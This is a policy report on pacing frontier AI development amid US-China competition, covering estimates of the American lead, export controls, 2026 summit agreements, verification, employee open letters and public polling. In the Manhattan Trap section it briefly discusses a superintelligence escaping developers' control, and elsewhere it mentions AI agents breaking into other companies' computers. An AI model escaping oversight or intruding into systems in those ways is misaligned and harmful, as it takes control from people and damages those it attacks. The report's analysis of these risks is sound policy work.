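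A shortage of chips may matter more in future. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 specialised chips and cites forecasts that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. Efficient methods can make up for a small shortage more easily than for a large one.

Epoch's seven-month estimate is also based on public models, and American companies keep some of their best models to themselves for months, so the real gap may be wider. It may also have changed since January, as AI began to speed up American research. Bauschard objects to reducing the gap to one number, because China could have AI working in more factories and vehicles while the United States had the best model. He would instead ask, for example, whether one side could carry out cyberattacks that the other could not detect, stop or recover from.

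### Whether China is racing

Official Chinese plans focus on putting AI to use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" initiative, which aims for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A country could meet these targets without having the world's most capable model. But in April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of general AI as well as its risks. Translators disagree about whether the Chinese term for "general AI" means AGI in the American sense or merely AI with many uses.

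Some Chinese companies are less ambiguous about their goals. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence.

Specialists disagree about how seriously China is pursuing general AI. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge found little evidence that China's leaders were racing towards superintelligence, and warned that American talk of a race could create one. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University have argued that China is pursuing general AI seriously, partly through approaches that Americans overlook, such as brain-inspired research and AI that learns by acting in the physical world. Both could be right if the government mostly wants AI for factories while some laboratories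 aim for general AI.

The objection applies even if China isn't racing, because a country that carries on will catch up with one that stops. Leaders of the four biggest AI companies have endorsed a slowdown, but Berkowitz observed in September that nothing similar was happening in China. Some Chinese companies and researchers have shown concern about safety. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. But no leading Chinese company has offered to slow down, and DeepSeek's failing grade in the *AI Safety Index* suggests its commitments have not led to much published safety work.

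If Chinese companies depend on learning from the outputs of American models, though, an American slowdown would slow them too, because they would have less to learn from. *America First*, an essay on Substack, calls it plausible that slowing American models would also slow open models elsewhere, but says this is speculation. The effect would shrink as China caught up, because there would be less left to copy.

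### Why winning might be self-defeating

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In response, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind such a race and examines what else follows from them. The assumptions are that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear power, and that states know this and care above all about survival.

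One consequence is a higher risk of war. A state that expected its rival to gain the power to disarm it would regard the rival's project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the project's data centres or chip factories first, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this:

- China could fail to grasp what was at stake, but then the United States would have no rival to race.
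- The project could stay secret, which is unlikely given the energy, buildings and staff it would need.
- China could expect to win, which would mean a contest so close that neither side had time for safety work.

Spying doesn't remove the problem, because the United States loses its lead if China can steal American models, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

The assumptions also imply a higher risk of losing control. A system that could overpower the world's armies would be catastrophic if it escaped its developers' control. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would have to appear suddenly, because rivals would see a gradual one coming and respond. Sudden progress leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and a race shifts effort away from them.

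Finally, the United States might lose the democracy it was trying to protect, even if it won the race. Whoever controlled such a system would have the same overwhelming advantage at home, so a company, a project leader or part of the security services could stage a coup more easily. The public would also have had no say in a project built quickly and in secret.

The argument about war supports an international agreement better than it supports caution. An American victory would threaten China however carefully the United States achieved it, and a slower project would give China more time to attack. The argument about control depends on the advantage being sudden and general. A narrow breakthrough, such as a reliable way of finding submarines, could weaken nuclear deterrence without anyone building a system that might escape. Concentrated power is a real danger, but an American could reasonably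 think a Chinese victory would be worse.

Katzke and Futerman also answer only the most extreme case for racing. Someone who expects AI to bring a useful but not decisive advantage can want the United States to stay ahead without accepting any of these consequences. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can try to keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

A country might still race to build superintelligence if it thinks holding back is riskier. For example, the United States might believe that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it instead, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the US government considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence because that carries the lower risk.

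The answer changes if the two outcomes are not equally bad. Suppose China's project would also carry a 10% chance of losing control. If the United States held back, the overall chance of losing control would fall from 10% to 2%, but there would be an 18% chance of Chinese domination. The United States should build only if it thinks Chinese domination is at least 44% as bad as losing control of a superintelligence. If losing control means human extinction, many people would put the figure lower, though many in Washington might not.

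An agreement could reduce the 20%. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, or coordination game. They assign each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. The threshold is low because they think a lone winner would gain little. If winning alone were worth 9.5 instead of 2, the threshold would be 67%, and if it were worth more than 10, the race would become a prisoner's dilemma.

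### Slowing by no more than the lead

Amodei answers the national objection by limiting the slowdown to the size of the American lead. Without an agreement with China, he writes, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead. If they slow down more, Chinese projects that are not slowing down will overtake them. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical nine-month lead, which is within the range Epoch AI found.

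| What American developers do | What China does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop improving capabilities for 6 months to do safety work | Carries on | The US is 3 months ahead |
| Stop for 12 months | Carries on | The US is 3 months behind |
| Work at half speed for 12 months | Carries on | The US is 3 months ahead |
| Stop for 12 months | Carries on at two-thirds speed | The US is 1 month ahead |

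The lead is long enough for six months of extra safety work but not for twelve, unless something also slows China. The rule therefore allows substantial care even if the national objection is entirely correct. Small measures use up very little of the lead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander argues that the effect of AI safety on the race is too small to matter, given how far ahead the United States is in computing power. This is a good argument for testing requirements that take a few weeks, but not for a year-long pause.

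Under Amodei's rule, a lead of seven or nine months is too short for the extra year or two of alignment work that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The remaining time has to come from lengthening the lead or getting China to slow down too. This is why he wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

Export controls lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. If the controls slowed Chinese progress by a third, the American lead would grow by four months in each year that American companies worked at full speed. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's national security policy, told the US Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls because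 they hold back its Chinese competitors.

The lead is also harder to use than it appears from the table. It is a national lead, and the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If one company used six months of it to slow down alone, it would probably fall behind its American rivals long before China overtook it, so the companies would have to slow down together. Theft could also wipe out the lead in a day. A developer that pauses should therefore first protect the model it has already built, which Anthropic said was one of its aims during its six-week delay.

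Nobody can measure the American lead over China accurately enough to spend all of it on safety work without risking falling behind. If the lead were actually four months, six months of safety work would put the United States two months behind. A government using its lead this way would therefore keep some of it in reserve, leaving less time for safety work.

### Whether export controls feed the rivalry

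The controls may make China more determined to compete. Bauschard argues that China would see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its time to act was running out. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and limiting China's access to them also reduces what China would lose if a war destroyed the factories.

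Controls also encourage China to make its own chips. According to the magazine Phenomenal World (2025), Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Trump in 2025 to drop a ban on sales to China by arguing that the United States was better off with China dependent on American designs. Security experts and former Trump officials called the decision a strategic misstep. Sacks defended such sales at the time, although more chips would help China catch up, as he warned a slowdown would when Amodei proposed one. He could answer that dependence gives Washington leverage, but it would have that leverage only if China chose to depend on American chips.

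In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was the best China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build up their own supply. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes his opinion that China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, US export controls still gain time, even though they push China to make its own chips. Liang of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips, which suggests that the controls have slowed at least one serious competitor.

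The harder problem is combining controls with an agreement. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that would leave it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both sides. Such a threat works only if China can avoid the punishment by agreeing. If Washington kept the strictest controls in place whatever China did, as Amodei's phrase might suggest, China would have less reason to slow down.

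### What the two governments agreed in 2026

During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, he and Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical wording from the White House and the Chinese State Council, so both governments put these commitments in writing. The White House said the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI.

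Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese computers, a quick call could stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack, but the channel would not make either country develop AI more slowly.

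Before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports just beforehand, which did not prevent the talks but may have affected what China was willing to offer.

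The following day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. In one version he described, humans would always take part in "any military decisions" made with AI, and in the other, no major military operation would start without a human. A drone that picked its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

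None of these agreements limits the pace of AI development. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI when the two met in Shenzhen, while Xi called for their countries to coordinate on safety. This is some evidence against the premise that China would never slow down. But a country that is behind gains from any rule that restrains the country ahead, and Xi did not offer to limit Chinese development.

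### Checking a slowdown

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI and to have few ties to the rest of the economy. Inspections have worked before under those conditions. Frontier AI in 2026 doesn't fit that description, because companies sell their most capable models to the public or to approved customers, and use the same chips to serve those customers and to train new models.

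Inspectors on site could tell the two uses apart, but their findings might also help a rival. Embedded evaluators can work inside Anthropic because the company trusts them not to tell OpenAI what they learn. Neither government would easily trust the other's inspectors that way. Export controls make verification harder still, because China has little reason to declare chips that its companies smuggled in, and nobody can check an inventory that leaves them out.

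The country in the lead can tolerate weaker verification. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead, both countries agree to work at half speed, and China secretly continues at full speed. The American lead shrinks by half a month every month, so the United States has 18 months to discover the cheating before China catches up. If the United States cheats instead, China is 18 months behind at the end of that period. American companies already use powerful models internally before announcing them, so China would have good reason to ask for evidence that they had slowed down.

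## What researchers, company staff and the public prefer

A slowdown would be easier to arrange if the people who build AI wanted one and voters accepted its downsides. Surveys and open letters give some idea of whether either is true. They can't show that slowing down is wise, because a majority can be wrong and the people who sign open letters are self-selected.

### AI researchers

The best-known survey of researchers dates from late 2023, when the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". Slightly more chose faster progress than slower.

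Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the survey worded the question, also gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Someone can consistently believe this and oppose delay, since waiting achieves little if safety work is slow. These researchers answered before AI agents had broken into other companies' computers, and they may think differently now.

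Newer studies are much smaller. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts on when developers should build AGI. Safety researchers mostly answered "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. But only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and no group came close to a consensus.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the frontier companies were. Company staff may be better judges because they see unreleased models, but they also have a motive to believe that their own work will change the world. Researchers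 who worry about automated research do not necessarily want to slow it down, and some of those interviewed thought that certain remedies might be worse than the problem.

### What company staff asked for

In July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026) and soon reached 1,171. By 4 August, when Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it, the statement had more than 1,300 (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

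The signatories warn that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They write that society may need to buy time, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

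The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down now, so ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), overstates their request. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories. He said they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support them, and did not want a pause.

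The statement also does not mention extinction or specify what the tools would be, what evidence should trigger their use or who would decide. Nate Soares, who wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether it was fairly likely or almost certain to collapse. He would have preferred the statement to say that society may need the option to stop. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agrees with Soares on the substance but thinks many fewer people would have signed the statement if it had used the word "stop".

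Senior people in the industry signed the statement, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety work at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing.

Most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared early signatures with the number of staff listed on LinkedIn.

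| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic employed about a fifth of the staff in this count but accounted for half of the signatures. Staff who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their careers or not heard about the statement in time. The LinkedIn count includes salespeople and accountants, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff would be much better evidence of what employees want.

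The statement is stronger evidence that insiders feel trapped by competition. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people time to make AI go well, "but no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now half wishes it were harder. People can be sincere about such pressure and still exaggerate it, since it gives them a reason to continue work that frightens them. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training without any of the tools the signatories had asked for, so companies could resist at least some of the pressure.

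John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to create "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. This means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In a coordination game, a developer does best to be careful only if it is confident enough that its rival will be too. Seeing a rival's senior scientists sign publicly can raise that confidence, while worries they keep private can't. But their signatures show only that they want the option to slow down, and most of them don't control their company's schedule.

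### Three open letters

The Future of Life Institute organised the two best-known earlier letters, which asked for much more.

| Letter | Request | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All developers should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments should step in if they refuse | Researchers, technology executives and members of the public |
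| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 50,000 people soon after publication |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for developing the tools to slow automated AI development | More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies |

Developers ignored the 2023 request. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that research continued and that current systems are far more powerful than the original GPT-4. The list of signatories was also unreliable at first. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reports that some people on it denied signing.

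The 2025 statement drew the widest range of supporters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* lists five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right. Some company employees signed it too, but chief scientists of leading companies signed the milder request of 2026. The number of signatures is therefore a poor way to compare the letters. Most of the fifty thousand outsiders who endorsed a ban in 2025 would lose little from it personally. The employees who signed in 2026 have much more to lose from a slowdown, but they endorsed only preparing for one.

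The federal government has not been receptive to employees' requests that it make a slowdown possible. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's answer that September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The same month, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws published a letter through the New York State Assembly (2026) asking the companies themselves to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately.

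One reader of Mowshowitz's post predicted that the employees' statement would fail because staff can pressure their managers but have little influence on national policy, as was true of the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that officials know how little they understand about AI, so a credible public warning helps them justify acting.

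### What Americans say about the pace

In a late-September poll of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC research centre, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly".

The result changes little when pollsters offer different answer options. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), based on a February survey, 63% said "too quickly" and 16% chose "not sure", which Pew offered as an option. Only 19% thought the pace was about right, compared with about 27% in the AP-NORC poll, so the uncertain people seem to come mostly from outside the worried majority.

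Polls test support for caution better when the question names something people would have to give up, because it is easy to tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report such a question from a nationally representative Gallup survey in spring 2025. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* covers a similar question about businesses from the same year. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll that named China. America's New Majority Project (2024) also named China in its survey, which it ran with a company founded by the Republican politician Newt Gingrich.

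| Reported by | Who answered | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| The Daily Beast | US public, 2025 | Get AI right, even if progress is slower | Advance rapidly, even if companies make mistakes | 77% to 23% |
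| Balara | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| America's New Majority Project | 2,000 registered voters, May 2024 | Put limits on AI development | Let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible | 50% to 33% |

Caution was the more popular choice in every survey, but the margins varied widely, perhaps because the questions were worded differently. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which makes caution sound like leaving things as they are. Almost nobody objects to a "careful approach", but "limits on development" sounds more like a sacrifice.

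Pollsters in the 2024 survey asked the same question before and after raising the threat of China leading the world in AI. According to America's New Majority Project, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, though half of the voters still wanted limits. Some of the increase may not be a real change of mind, because people who hear a question again after a warning may guess which answer the pollster wants.

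*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a more recent poll that explicitly raised the possibility that the United States might lose its lead to China. Even so, a majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April wanted stricter rules, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. The risk is still vague, however, because falling behind could mean that Chinese chatbots become slightly better or that China can disable American weapons. A voter might accept the first but not the second.

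### Rules or a ban

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters whether they preferred a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, or another policy (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

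Supporters of a ban could quote the 63% and opponents the 21%, although the same people gave both answers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that 64% of 2,000 American adults thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. That is close to the 63%, but some of these people might prefer strict rules to holding back superhuman AI if they had that choice. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

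Few of these survey questions describe pacing, which falls between standards and a ban. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That position is close to what Amodei and OpenAI propose, but people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when they aren't given an alternative. In the same survey, 55% supported international coordination on AI standards and 26% opposed it.

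### Wanting to lead as well

Most Americans also want their country to be ahead in AI. Polls report different levels of support mostly because they group the answers differently. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of 3,488 adults called American leadership extremely or very important, and another 34% called it somewhat important. The total of 77% is close to Gallup's 79%, and to the 72% who rated the importance of U.S. leadership at six or more out of ten in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025).

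People rate safety as more important than leadership when they rate several goals separately. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

People who know more about AI do not consistently favor speed or caution. The Future of Life Institute found that people who knew more about current AI were more likely to support strong regulation. RAND found that people who rated themselves as more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership. These findings are compatible, since someone can want the United States both to lead and to regulate its companies.

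Many people are probably mistaken about who is ahead. In Pew's June survey, 36% thought China had the more advanced AI and only 12% thought the United States did, although Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed by about seven months. This makes polls that mention a trade-off with China harder to interpret, because people who think the United States has already lost its lead may see little left to lose by regulating, or may want American companies to hurry. The polls show that voters would tolerate some loss of competitiveness, but they don't show that voters have weighed the size of the American lead against the time that safety work needs.

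AI may not decide many votes. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for an organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had opposed. Half of the voters thought AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among the 13 issues they rated. Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to support. In an AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while the Democrats and the Republicans were each trusted by just over a fifth. A government could therefore probably slow AI without angering most voters, but it would also lose few votes by refusing.

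### Opinion in other countries

A slowdown that included China would need support beyond the United States. People elsewhere are often more hopeful about AI than Americans are. Gallup found that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries, though worry was high in Western ones. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that people in important American allies increasingly think China leads in AI. Allied governments whose voters believe this may find it harder to justify a slowdown that China has not joined.

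Chinese respondents are among the most positive about AI. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of them thought products that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos questions people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. The question was also about products, not the pace of research, and someone who likes an AI translator may still want developers to test the next frontier model for longer. But if the difference is real, Chinese leaders face less public pressure to slow down than American leaders do, and public opinion also has less influence on policy in China.
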